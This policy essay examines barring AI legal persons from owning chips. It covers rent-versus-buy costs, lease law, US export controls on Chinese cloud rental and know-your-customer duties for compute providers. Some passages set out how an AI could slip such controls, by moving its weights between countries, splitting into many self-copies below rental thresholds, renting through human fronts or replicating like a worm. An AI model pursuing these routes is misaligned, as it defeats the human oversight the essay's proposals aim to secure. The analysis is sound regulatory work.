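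Contracts could reduce an AI's fear of eviction while keeping much of the deterrent. A contract might let the provider suspend an AI immediately in an emergency, followed by a quick court review, but not evict it without a reason. If AWS ends a contract for its own convenience, it leaves the customer's content in place for 30 days and lets a customer who has paid its bills retrieve it. An AI that could likewise save its weights and rent elsewhere would have much less to fear from eviction than one that expected deletion. But people who want a dependable off switch may object to this, because an AI that can always move is hard to stop.

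Owning chips would mainly protect an AI from private cloud providers. A government could still seize the chips or cut off the electricity. Whether owning chips makes the AI more peaceful depends on whether it fears cloud providers or governments more, and there is no evidence on that yet.

### What renting costs

The ban would also cost an AI money, because rent has to cover the provider's profit as well as the chip. The time it takes for a purchase to pay for itself is the price of the chip divided by the hourly saving:

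break-even hours = purchase price ÷ (hourly rent − hourly running cost)

Suppose a chip costs $40,000 installed and $0.60 an hour to run, and rents for $2.50 an hour. Owning it saves $1.90 an hour, so the owner recovers the purchase price after about 21,000 hours, or 2.4 years of constant use. That period falls to 2.1 years at October's index price of $2.74 for an H100, and to 1.6 years at the median advertised price of $3.53. The purchase price and running cost are assumptions, and a buyer of thousands of chips might pay quite different amounts.

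The calculation favors owning because it leaves out interest and idle time. Interest at 10% a year would move the break-even point at $2.50 from 2.4 years to about 2.9. Even without interest, an owner that used the chip only half the time would need 4.8 years to break even, assuming an idle chip cost nothing to run. By then, newer chips may have made the chip much less valuable.

For a single training run, renting is easier. Renting one chip for a hundred days would cost $6,000. An owner would pay $40,000 for the chip and about $1,400 to run it, and would have to resell it for more than $35,400 to spend less than the renter. An AI that wanted to train one successor quickly would lose little or nothing by being unable to buy chips.

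A steady user would lose more by renting. Over five years of constant use, the owner in this example pays about $66,000 and the renter about $110,000, or 65% more. The difference should be smaller in practice, because a five-year contract would normally be cheaper per hour than an hourly rental. The renter also bears the risk that prices rise before it renews. For an AI with steady work, the ban would be like a substantial tax on compute, but one that a profitable AI could pay.

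An AI could rent chips from a provider and separately pay for a share of what those chips earn. This would recover part of the provider's margin and protect the AI against rising rents. Hart and Moore distinguish control over an asset from a claim on its profits, and point out that a company can buy a share of the profits by contract without buying control. The arrangement would be legal if the ban covered only title.

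### When a lease amounts to ownership

Accountants and courts already have to decide, for reasons unrelated to AI, when a lease should be treated as something closer to ownership. Under older accounting rules, companies that rented expensive things such as aircraft for years could often keep the resulting debts off their balance sheets. IFRS 16, the international accounting standard on leases, makes them record most leases, so it has to define how a lease differs from an ordinary service.

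Under IFRS 16, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of a particular asset for a period of time. Control means the right to substantially all the economic benefit from using the asset during that period, and the right to direct how and for what purpose it is used. If the supplier can swap the asset at any time during the period and would gain by doing so, the customer doesn't control a particular asset and has only bought a service. A right to swap the asset only when it needs repair doesn't count. American accounting rules define a lease in nearly the same way.

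OpenAI's arrangement with CoreWeave would probably qualify as a lease, because OpenAI gets exclusive use of its reserved machines and decides what to run on them. But CoreWeave may replace machines with equivalent ones, so the classification depends on whether it could do this freely and profitably. An ordinary hourly rental usually wouldn't qualify, since the provider can put the customer on any suitable machine. Buying a model's output wouldn't either, because the seller decides which chips process the request.

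A customer that passes this test records a right to use the chip and a debt for the rent, but not ownership of the chip itself. IFRS 16 has a second test that comes closer to ownership. It requires the lessor, the company renting out the chip, to judge whether the lease transfers substantially all the risks and rewards of owning the asset. Signs that it does include a lease that covers most of the asset's useful life and payments whose present value is nearly all of what the asset is worth.

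The chip in the earlier example illustrates how easily a lease could meet this test. After the $0.60 hourly running cost is subtracted, a five-year lease at $2.50 an hour brings in about $16,700 a year for the hardware. At a 10% discount rate, those five annual payments are worth about $63,000 today, far more than the chip's $40,000 price. Even at $1.80 an hour, the payments would roughly equal that price. An accountant could therefore conclude that the tenant had, in economic terms, bought the chip.

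American commercial law makes a different distinction, between a true lease and a sale disguised as one. The issue usually comes up when a tenant goes bankrupt and its other creditors want the equipment. Under a true lease the equipment belongs to the landlord, but in a disguised sale the tenant has in effect bought it on credit, and the supposed landlord is a lender with the equipment as collateral. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with some variations, courts decide which it is from the facts of the deal, whatever the parties called it.

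Under the Code, a lease is automatically a disguised sale if the tenant cannot cancel its obligation to pay and the landlord will get back nothing of real value. The second condition is met, for example, if the lease lasts for the rest of the equipment's economic life, or if the tenant can buy the equipment at the end for a token sum such as one dollar. High rent alone doesn't make a lease a sale, even if the payments are worth more than the equipment.

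These tests can give different results for the same chip. If a chip has an economic life of seven years and the tenant must return it after five, the landlord gets back something of value, so a court would probably call the deal a true lease. An accountant might still treat it as a purchase because of the payments. If the chip's economic life is only five years, the court would also treat the deal as a purchase. Nobody knows for certain how long today's chips will be worth running, so a five-year lease is close to the line between a lease and a purchase.

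A tenant could avoid the Code's automatic rule, which treats some leases as sales, by keeping a real right to cancel, although a court could still find a disguised sale on the facts as a whole. Microsoft, for instance, offers five-year reservations on some machines that can be ended early for a 35% fee. An ownership ban that relied on the commercial-law test would cover an AI that bought a chip in instalments and called the payments rent, but it would miss nearly everything that frontier developers do now.

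### Own, control or use

A more broadly worded ban could cover these leases. The table applies three possible rules, each of which bars AI legal persons from doing one thing with AI chips.

| Arrangement | Ban on "owning" | Ban on "controlling" | Ban on "using" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden once the AI runs anything on the chip |
| Five-year dedicated lease | Allowed, unless it is a disguised sale | Forbidden | Forbidden |
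| Hourly rental | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Bought model output | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |

A ban on owning is the easiest to apply, because a court can check who holds title and use existing law to detect disguised sales. It is also the easiest to avoid. An AI could pay a human to buy chips and lease them to it for five years at a time, with no option to purchase, and this would be a lease rather than a disguised sale.

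A ban on controlling chips would fit the economics better than a ban on owning them. Grossman and Hart define ownership roughly as the power to exercise control, and a tenant with OpenAI's terms has much of that power. But it would be hard to decide how much control is too much. An hourly customer chooses what a chip does for an hour, which is control in the everyday sense but usually not under IFRS 16. The law could limit exclusive use to, say, three months, but it would have to count renewals, or an AI could keep the same chips for five years by signing twenty three-month leases in a row.

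Such a rule might also push AIs away from long leases towards hourly rental, where standard terms give the provider more power to intervene. Someone who mainly wanted AIs to be easy to shut off would welcome this, but the law could achieve it more directly by letting AIs sign long leases and forbidding providers to give up the right to suspend them.

A ban on using chips would leave the fewest gaps, but it would be unworkable if taken literally. Even buying an answer from another company's model uses chips on the AI's behalf, so a court would have to decide whether the AI or the seller was using them. More importantly, a law that forbade an AI legal person to use any chips would forbid it to run and make its other rights worthless. The law would have to permit some use and specify how much or for what purpose.

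## What happened when chips could be rented but not bought?

After the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Chinese companies rented large numbers of the same chips in other Asian countries and used them over the internet. This was usually legal, and the US government did little to stop it for the next four years. In November 2026 it limited this with a rule that makes a data centre's supply of American chips depend on whom it rents them to. The four years before that rule are the closest real case to an ownership ban with an open rental market.

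### Why renting did not count as exporting

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of sensitive technology for the US Commerce Department, runs the chip controls. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), American companies have typically needed a BIS licence since October 2022 to sell chips above certain technical thresholds to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. But the controls applied only to exports, which BIS understood as things that leave the country, such as a crate of servers or a downloaded program. They did not cover a Chinese engineer logging in to a server in Malaysia, because the engineer receives no hardware.

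According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS's position dates from a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which it concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. A cloud company could therefore rent chips to customers even when it could not legally sell chips to them. BIS treated software in much the same way. Letting foreigners use a program on an American server was not an export if they couldn't download it or obtain its code.

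BIS had more power over some of these rentals than it used. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that a chip in a foreign data centre had to be exported at some point, so BIS could have licensed the shipment on condition that the buyer didn't rent to Chinese companies. It couldn't do this for data centres inside the United States, because an American company that buys chips for use at home exports nothing, even if its parent is foreign.

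Tan suspects that the government left the gap open partly on purpose. Rentals earned money for American companies, let the government see some of what Chinese developers were doing, and gave it a threat to use later.

### Who rented, and how many

Two rentals are documented in some detail. Tan cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. The next month, the Chinese technology group Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider to use 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips.

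Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, but the number of chips is less clear. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity being built in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand on contracts of five to seven years. Chinese customers probably rent chips in the United States too, though there is much less information about this. Tan thinks they prefer other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

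The amount of US compute that China rents is very uncertain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure would be possible only if nobody else rented any. It starts with the roughly 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, a later and higher count than the 15 million mentioned earlier. Subtracting the chips sold to China and to companies without a cloud business leaves 16 million. Subtracting those that American frontier laboratories use leaves 11 million, and further deductions leave 9 million.

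The lower figure, 670,000, is based on rentals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. King also cites a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk, which estimated about 1 million. The 670,000 figure is slightly more than SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025 and less than half of what OpenAI was using. All of China's reported renting might therefore provide about as much compute as one American frontier developer uses.

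Renting chips would still add a lot to China's computing power. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calculates that 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would raise it by about 60% in 2026. That implies a base of about 1.1 million, which may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That puts the total at about 2 million, so the rented chips would add about a third. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of 2.8 million based on how much compute Chinese companies need, and on that base the rented chips would add about a quarter.

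By these figures, Chinese companies got about as much compute by renting legally as by smuggling. Both numbers could easily be off by a factor of two, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An AI legal person that could not buy chips would have similar options. It could rent them openly, or pay somebody to buy them and hide who owned them.

The restrictions on sales also seem to have worked rather well at limiting how many chips China owned. King expects the chips that China owns in 2026 to amount to less than 5% of what the United States has. Adding 60% through renting would bring that to no more than 8%. So renting didn't come close to cancelling the effect of the controls on the country as a whole, but it gave some companies access to chips they couldn't legally buy, because the limits on sales didn't apply to the cloud. King notes that Nvidia could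 not sell Blackwells to Chinese customers at all and that licences for the older H200 reportedly stopped at 75,000 chips per customer.

It is hard to tell why Chinese companies didn't rent more compute. They had to compete with everyone else for scarce capacity, and they may have feared that Washington would cut them off. According to Tan, their own government was also pressing them to use Chinese chips. An AI legal person would face the first two problems but probably not the third.

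### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore with sites in Malaysia, is the best-known case but also the least well established. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange $12 billion of chip deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. American intelligence officials reportedly suspected the executive of working for the Chinese state, but NPR has not verified this. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

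These are allegations, and the main one concerns smuggling rather than renting. If chips did travel from Malaysia to China without a licence, that was already illegal. The estimates of rented compute are not evidence that this happened. The affair still mattered politically. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026 after reports about his ties to the former Megaspeed executive. A rule on renting followed within days, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. NPR reports that the Trump administration had until then resisted adding such rules.

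### Early attempts to close the gap

The Biden administration made the first serious attempt to restrict chip rental in January 2025, days before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with some limits on cloud access, but it would still have allowed a good deal of renting. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations, approved data-centre operators could rent out chips for inference and sell access to models, unless the United States restricted the same activities at home. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

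That announcement accidentally made it less clear who could buy chips, because some exporters could take it to mean that a Chinese company's foreign branches no longer needed a licence. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that these branches did need one, and that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule. The guidance did not make data centres stop using the chips they already had. It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies had obtained through foreign branches over the year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Some of the Chinese computing in Southeast Asia may therefore run on chips that Chinese companies own.

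BIS first wrote conditions on remote access into a chip licence policy in January 2026, when it began to consider sales of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), applicants must show that the buyer checks its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. They must also list remote users who are in China or certain other countries, or whose parent companies are headquartered there. But these conditions only covered chips going to China or Macau, so they didn't apply to a Chinese company that rented Blackwells in Indonesia.

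Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the authority to control remote use of a chip as well as its shipment. The act would cover data centres in the United States, and BIS could seek civil and criminal penalties against providers that broke its rules. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and passed a revised one by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. In mid-2026 the Senate's own version, S. 3519, was still in committee. If the two houses don't agree on a text before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

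The House and Senate texts differ mainly in which services they cover, and that difference would matter just as much in a law about AI legal persons. The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service, the plain rental of machines. IAPS points out that a company could avoid the Senate's rules by training a model on a managed platform, where the provider operates the machines and the customer supplies the data and instructions. IAPS wants the Senate to add these platforms.

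The House text appears to go further and cover finished software used over the internet, which could include AI models. IAPS doesn't oppose this, but warns that Congress would be giving the executive a broad power and should set its limits carefully. The Commerce Secretary has already told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to foreigners anywhere in the world. It was unclear whether this applied to people who only used the models online, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access.

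### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS finally issued a rule without waiting for Congress. It was an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November 2026 even though the public could comment until 19 January 2027. Most of the provisions on renting are in a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. This section requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that rents too much compute to certain customers, but it doesn't classify cloud service itself as an export.

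Suppose a cloud company in Japan orders 2,000 B200s from a server maker and plans to rent them to a Chinese AI laboratory. Whether the server maker needs a licence depends on several things.

The rule applies only to controlled chips, such as B200s. Suppliers can't avoid it by assembling the servers outside the United States. Export law often exempts foreign-made goods with only a small share of American parts, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), explains that suppliers can't use that exemption here.

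The rule's headquarters test covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. That list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese, but an independent Singaporean company doesn't, even if it rents chips in the same building.

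The compute also has to exceed 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the government's measure of chip power. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s. On that basis, the threshold is about 760 H100s, which would cost about $50,000 a day, or $18 million a year, to rent at October's index price. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them would reach the threshold. The Japanese order is about six times the threshold. INF Tech's chips would have been about seven times the threshold if they were as fast as B200s, and Tencent's 45 times.

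The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute but not how much it can compute in total, because TPP doesn't depend on how long the customer keeps the chips.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several networked buildings, because the rule adds up compute across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. That would suit inference or small experiments, which divide up easily. A single large training run needs fast links between the sites, and those might make the sites count as linked.

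Finally, the server maker needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which in export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. A company can't protect itself by deliberately not asking. BIS expects suppliers and data centres to check their customers carefully, including who owns or controls them indirectly. If all the conditions are met, the server maker has to apply for a licence, and BIS decides case by case.

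The duty continues after the sale. If the Japanese company truthfully said it would serve only Japanese customers, then switched to a Chinese customer a year later, the data centre's owner or operator would need a licence for the change. This matters because many companies can be involved in a data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in earlier guidance that one company may own the building, another the chips, and others may guard the site, secure the software or use the compute.

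Data centres that were already renting this much to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Under the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the stated penalty for continuing without one is to "face future export restrictions". BIS is relying on most data centres wanting more American chips, and the penalty would deter a data centre less if it never expected to buy another. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes "contestable" claims about whether some earlier deployments were legal, so there may be lawsuits over existing services.

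The rule has several exceptions and one companion measure:

- The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or posts for social-media users. ByteDance could therefore rent chips to choose videos but not, above the threshold, to train a language model. The same chips can do both jobs, so someone has to check which one they are doing.
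- A 30-day grace period covers some shipments that were already on their way.
- Nearly all advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will rent them, because the government thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed.

The biggest remaining gap is probably inside the United States. BIS describes the restriction as applying to the supply of overseas data centres. A cloud company that buys chips in America and installs them in Virginia exports nothing, so it can apparently still rent them to a Chinese company. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to try American ones. Closing the gap would probably require legislation from Congress, such as the Remote Access Security Act.

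### Was it a good idea?

Supporters mostly argue that the rules should be consistent. If a Chinese company is too dangerous to be sold a chip, they see little reason to let it train a model on one in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents the rule this way in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), saying that it is aligning its treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing loopholes that he said China had exploited "for years".

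Possessing the chips does matter for some purposes, such as the autonomous weapons and battlefield decisions Tan mentions, where an army can't depend on a connection to another country. But rented chips are good enough for training a model or analysing intelligence. The argument from consistency is therefore strong when the worry is AI development, as it is with a ban on AI ownership of chips.

Some of the objections in Tan's survey, written six months before the rule, depend on relations with China. Beijing might retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and weapons. It might also speed up its efforts to make its own chips. The United States can use the threat of a cut-off only once, so it might have done better to save it for a more dangerous moment.

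Other objections would apply to any rule that makes the owners of rented chips check their customers. BIS already struggles to enforce the controls on hardware, so cloud companies would have to do most of the checking and pay for it. Some foreign data centres might prefer to buy Chinese chips that came without such duties. Chinese manufacturers have very few chips to export at the moment, but that could change.

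Restrictions on renting may also reduce what the US government can see. A Chinese company that uses an American cloud leaves traces that US agencies can lawfully collect. If the company moves to Chinese chips, the agencies lose that information. But cloud companies say they generally don't monitor what their customers run, so nobody outside government knows how much the agencies were learning.

Tan also questions whether the rentals were large enough to worry about. INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adapt an existing frontier model, but Tan says training a new one would take orders of magnitude more. This is a fair point about INF Tech, but it is weaker for Tencent, whose rental was more than six times as large. Tan considers each customer separately, but if the reported total of 670,000 chips is right, Chinese companies together were renting enough for frontier work.

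### Would the same approach work for AI legal persons?

The Chinese case supports the main objection to an ownership ban. For four years, a rule against buying the best chips left them available to anyone who could afford to rent them, and large companies signed long contracts. The low national total would do little to reassure someone worried about AI legal persons, because an ownership ban would fail if even one dangerous AI rented enough compute to train a successor. Export controls can succeed by keeping a whole country behind, even if a few companies get the chips they want.

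The November rule suggests that a legislature could respond by putting the duty on the companies that supply and rent out chips, rather than on the AI. A country wouldn't need export law for providers in its own territory, since it could make this duty a condition of doing business there. Control over chip supplies would help it reach providers abroad, but only if everyone wanted its chips, and today that mainly means the United States. The US government would also have to care about AI legal persons as much as it cares about China.

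The headquarters test is much harder to transfer to AIs. A company has one headquarters, which it usually can't move unnoticed. An AI legal person might keep its weights in three countries, run on servers in a fourth and move to a fifth overnight. A law could give each AI a registered home, like a company's, but an AI free to choose would register wherever the rules were mildest.

It would make more sense for providers to check whether a customer anywhere in the world is an AI legal person than to check where the customer is. But legal personhood granted in one country doesn't automatically apply in another. Suppose one country recognised an AI as a person and its neighbour, like Idaho or Utah today, treated it as software. A provider in the second country would regard the AI as a program and the human or company that opened the account as its customer. The law would have to cover any AI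 that held rights anywhere, even if the provider's own courts didn't recognise those rights.

A rule for AIs could usefully borrow wording from § 744.24, which covers compute supplied "to or for" a Chinese company and both direct and indirect access. Such a rule would cover a human who rented chips on an AI's behalf, at least if the provider had reason to suspect it. The ultimate-parent test could cover a company whose shares an AI owned, but not one that humans owned and an AI ran.

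AIs that can copy themselves would create a problem that BIS hasn't had to deal with. If Tencent sets up a hundred subsidiaries, the headquarters test links them all to the same parent. If an AI made a hundred copies of itself and each became a legal person, there would be no parent. Each copy could rent 700 H100s and stay below a threshold like the one in the November rule, while together they used 70,000. The law would need a way to decide when copies count as one customer, for instance because they share money or work towards the same goals. That would be much harder to establish than who owns a subsidiary.

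A Chinese company that is refused rented chips still has its staff, offices and whatever chips it can get at home, but an AI legal person under an ownership ban would stop running. A threshold like the one BIS uses, which leaves rentals below 12 million TPP alone, avoids this reasonably well, although BIS didn't choose that number with AI tenants in mind.

In one respect, AI legal persons should be easier to regulate than China. China could retaliate against restrictions by limiting rare earth exports, and it could rely on its own chip industry. An AI could do neither unless a country took its side. A government might well do so to attract AIs that paid taxes and rented a lot of chips, and providers there could build their business on customers turned away elsewhere. The United States has already threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion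 of the November rule, and it would probably need to make similar threats to enforce restrictions on AIs.

The government took just over four years to go from its first controls on chip sales to a rule on renting, and by then Chinese companies held contracts with years left to run. The same could happen with AIs, because an AI legal person could sign a seven-year lease on the day it gained the right to make contracts. A legislature that wanted to limit what AIs could rent would find it much easier to have the limit in place by that day than to break the leases afterwards.

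## Can cloud providers tell who the customer is?

Cloud providers can usually find out which person or company opened an account, but they have no reliable way to tell whether an AI is behind it. If AI legal persons faced a limit on what they could rent, a provider couldn't apply it to an AI it mistook for an ordinary customer. Identity checks would probably work fairly well for the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, and badly for an AI that rents a few dozen chips to run itself. Since 2021, the United States has been considering whether to require such checks, but it seems to have no general requirement in force. India introduced one in 2022.

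### How a know-your-customer duty works

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a business to establish who its customers are before serving them. The best-developed version is in banking, where governments use it to combat money laundering and terrorist financing.

Suppose a company called Northgate asks to rent 5,000 chips from a cloud provider. The provider first collects Northgate's name, registered address and directors' names. These details could be false, so the provider then checks them against official documents or a government register. Northgate may belong to a second company, which belongs to a third, and the provider has to trace the chain to the people at the end, called the beneficial owners. American rules on company ownership define a beneficial owner as an individual who has substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it.

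The provider keeps a record of what it found and how, in case investigators need it later. It also watches the account for changes, such as a new owner or a sudden jump in use, and reports suspicious ones to the government. If it can't work out who Northgate is, it turns Northgate away. These steps depend largely on tracing the owners correctly. If a provider confirms that a company is real but misses the person controlling it, its records will be about the wrong party.

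### From banks to cloud companies

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for American compute providers. It suggested thorough checks only for customers above a threshold of roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and only a handful of models had needed that much at the time.

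A provider already counts chip-hours to bill customers, so it can estimate each customer's total compute without reading any code or data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

Above the threshold, the provider would ask for much the same details as it asked of Northgate, plus the general purpose of the work and details of any subletting. It would report customers that matched the government's high-risk profile. Warning signs might include money from an unclear source or a request for far more compute than the leading models need. Both signs could be useful against an AI with hidden plans, since a new company with no history and a huge budget ought to attract questions whoever runs it.

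Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far below the threshold or well above it, so providers would have few borderline customers to watch closely. A customer who wants thousands of connected chips also has to order them in advance and negotiate with a sales team, which gives the provider time to investigate.

The threshold is much less useful against an AI that rents compute only to keep itself running. Egan and Heim focus on developing models and leave inference for later work. At October's index price, a hundred H100s cost about $2.4 million a year, so an AI could run on them for two decades before spending as much as it cost to train GPT-4. Egan and Heim also suggest combining their scheme with a light check on all cloud customers, which would be the only check most AI legal persons face.

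*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes identity checks part of a broader job for compute providers. Governments already give private companies similar jobs. Airlines, for example, must check passengers' identities and deny boarding to some. The table lists the four roles that Heim and colleagues propose and what they considered technically feasible in 2024.

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
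|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects the data centre, its network and its customers' models against theft and attack | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against persistent experts with large resources |
| Record keeper | Keeps information about customers and how much compute they use | High, because providers already keep such records |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and whether their claims about their work are true | Likely for identity and for the amount of compute, but not for details of code or data that the provider can't see |
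| Enforcer | Slows, suspends or closes the account of a customer that breaks the rules | High for an account, but not for a particular model unless the provider can see what the customer is running |

A serious problem with AI legal persons is that cloud providers can only partly enforce court orders against them. Suppose a court bars an AI from using compute for a year. Its provider can close its account the same day, but normally can't recognise a copy of the AI running in somebody else's account, because it doesn't inspect the weights that customers load. Heim and colleagues think further technical work might make it possible to recognise such copies. For now, a provider can only act against accounts, so it has to know which ones belong to the AI.

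If the checks fail and an AI causes harm from a rented server, records could still help investigators find the account and whoever paid for it. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to companies that use their own chips, so that nobody could avoid them by calling the use "internal". Otherwise, an AI that managed a cloud company could give itself compute without becoming a customer.

### What the United States proposed

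American interest in checking cloud customers began with concern about hackers. According to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, Chinese and Russian hackers rent American servers to get an American internet address, and the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed an executive order on the subject. The law firm Wiley wrote in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the order would lead to know-your-customer-type requirements for many technology companies.

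President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a second concern, that foreigners might train dangerous models on American servers. The Department of Commerce (2024) drew on both orders when it proposed a rule for IaaS providers on 29 January 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text.

The proposal would have required a provider to first establish whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If they were, the rest of the rule would not have applied. For a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect a name, an address, contact details and the source of payment, as well as the IP addresses from which the customer used the account and the times of use. It would have had to verify the customer's identity before opening any account, including a free trial, and keep the records for at least two years after the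 account closed or the customer last used it.

A provider needed procedures for refusing or closing an account when it couldn't verify the customer. It could give the customer restricted access while it kept checking. Foreign resellers of American compute had to make the same checks. If a provider knew that a reseller had failed to correct its shortcomings, it had 30 days to end the relationship.

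The proposal would also have required providers to report large training runs. A provider would have had 15 days to tell the department once it knew that a foreign customer's deal could produce a large model suited to malicious hacking. It would have had to name the customer, estimate the number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of chip, and describe how the customer protected the model's weights. The department left the technical definition of such a model to later guidance.

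The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so a provider that broke the rule on a $50 million rental could have owed $100 million. People who broke it wilfully could have gone to prison for up to 20 years.

Two of its less prominent provisions would be useful in a law about AIs. The Secretary of Commerce could have barred American providers from serving customers in a country where many people used American cloud services for hacking. A similar power would help against a country that registered AIs with few checks. The Secretary could also have exempted a provider from the identity checks if it ran a good programme for detecting abuse. This exemption might work well for AI customers, because a provider can sometimes see that an account is doing something dangerous without knowing who is behind it.

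The proposal does not appear to have become law. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and two years later Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* still listed it as "processing consultation". Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that Biden's AI order is no longer in force. This weakens the legal basis for requiring training reports, but Trump's 2021 order would apparently still support the identity checks.

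The Remote Access Security Act wouldn't create a general KYC duty either, because it would only let BIS control remote use that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Under those controls, providers would have to know enough about a customer to tell whether a licence was needed. A customer with no connection to a restricted country might never have to prove anything.

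### What providers have to check today

American cloud companies currently seem to have only narrower duties. The November 2026 export rule gives data centres a reason to find out where their largest customers are headquartered. According to a brief by the data company Kharon, BIS also warned in May 2025 that cloud services for Chinese-headquartered AI developers might need a licence if the provider knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Neither the rule nor the warning requires a provider to identify everyone who rents a server.

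India went much further in April 2022, when its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, issued *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), which apply to data centres and cloud companies, among others. These businesses must record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, the internet addresses it uses, its reason for renting and its "ownership pattern". They must keep this information for at least five years after the customer leaves. CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) delayed the duty to validate names and addresses by three months, to 25 September 2022.

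The Indian duty has no minimum size, so it covers a student renting one small server as well as a laboratory renting thousands of chips. That makes it much broader than Egan and Heim's proposal, and more relevant to an AI that needs only enough compute to run. But the directions don't define "ownership pattern", so it is unclear how far a provider must trace a company's owners. They were written to help investigate cyberattacks, and they don't require providers to check whether the customer is an AI.

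### When the customer may be an AI

In a footnote on AI customers, Egan and Heim imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out compute to copy itself. They want providers to make sure that customers are legitimate legal entities. Today that check would exclude any AI acting in its own name, but if the law recognised AIs as legal persons, they would count as legitimate legal entities and pass the check.

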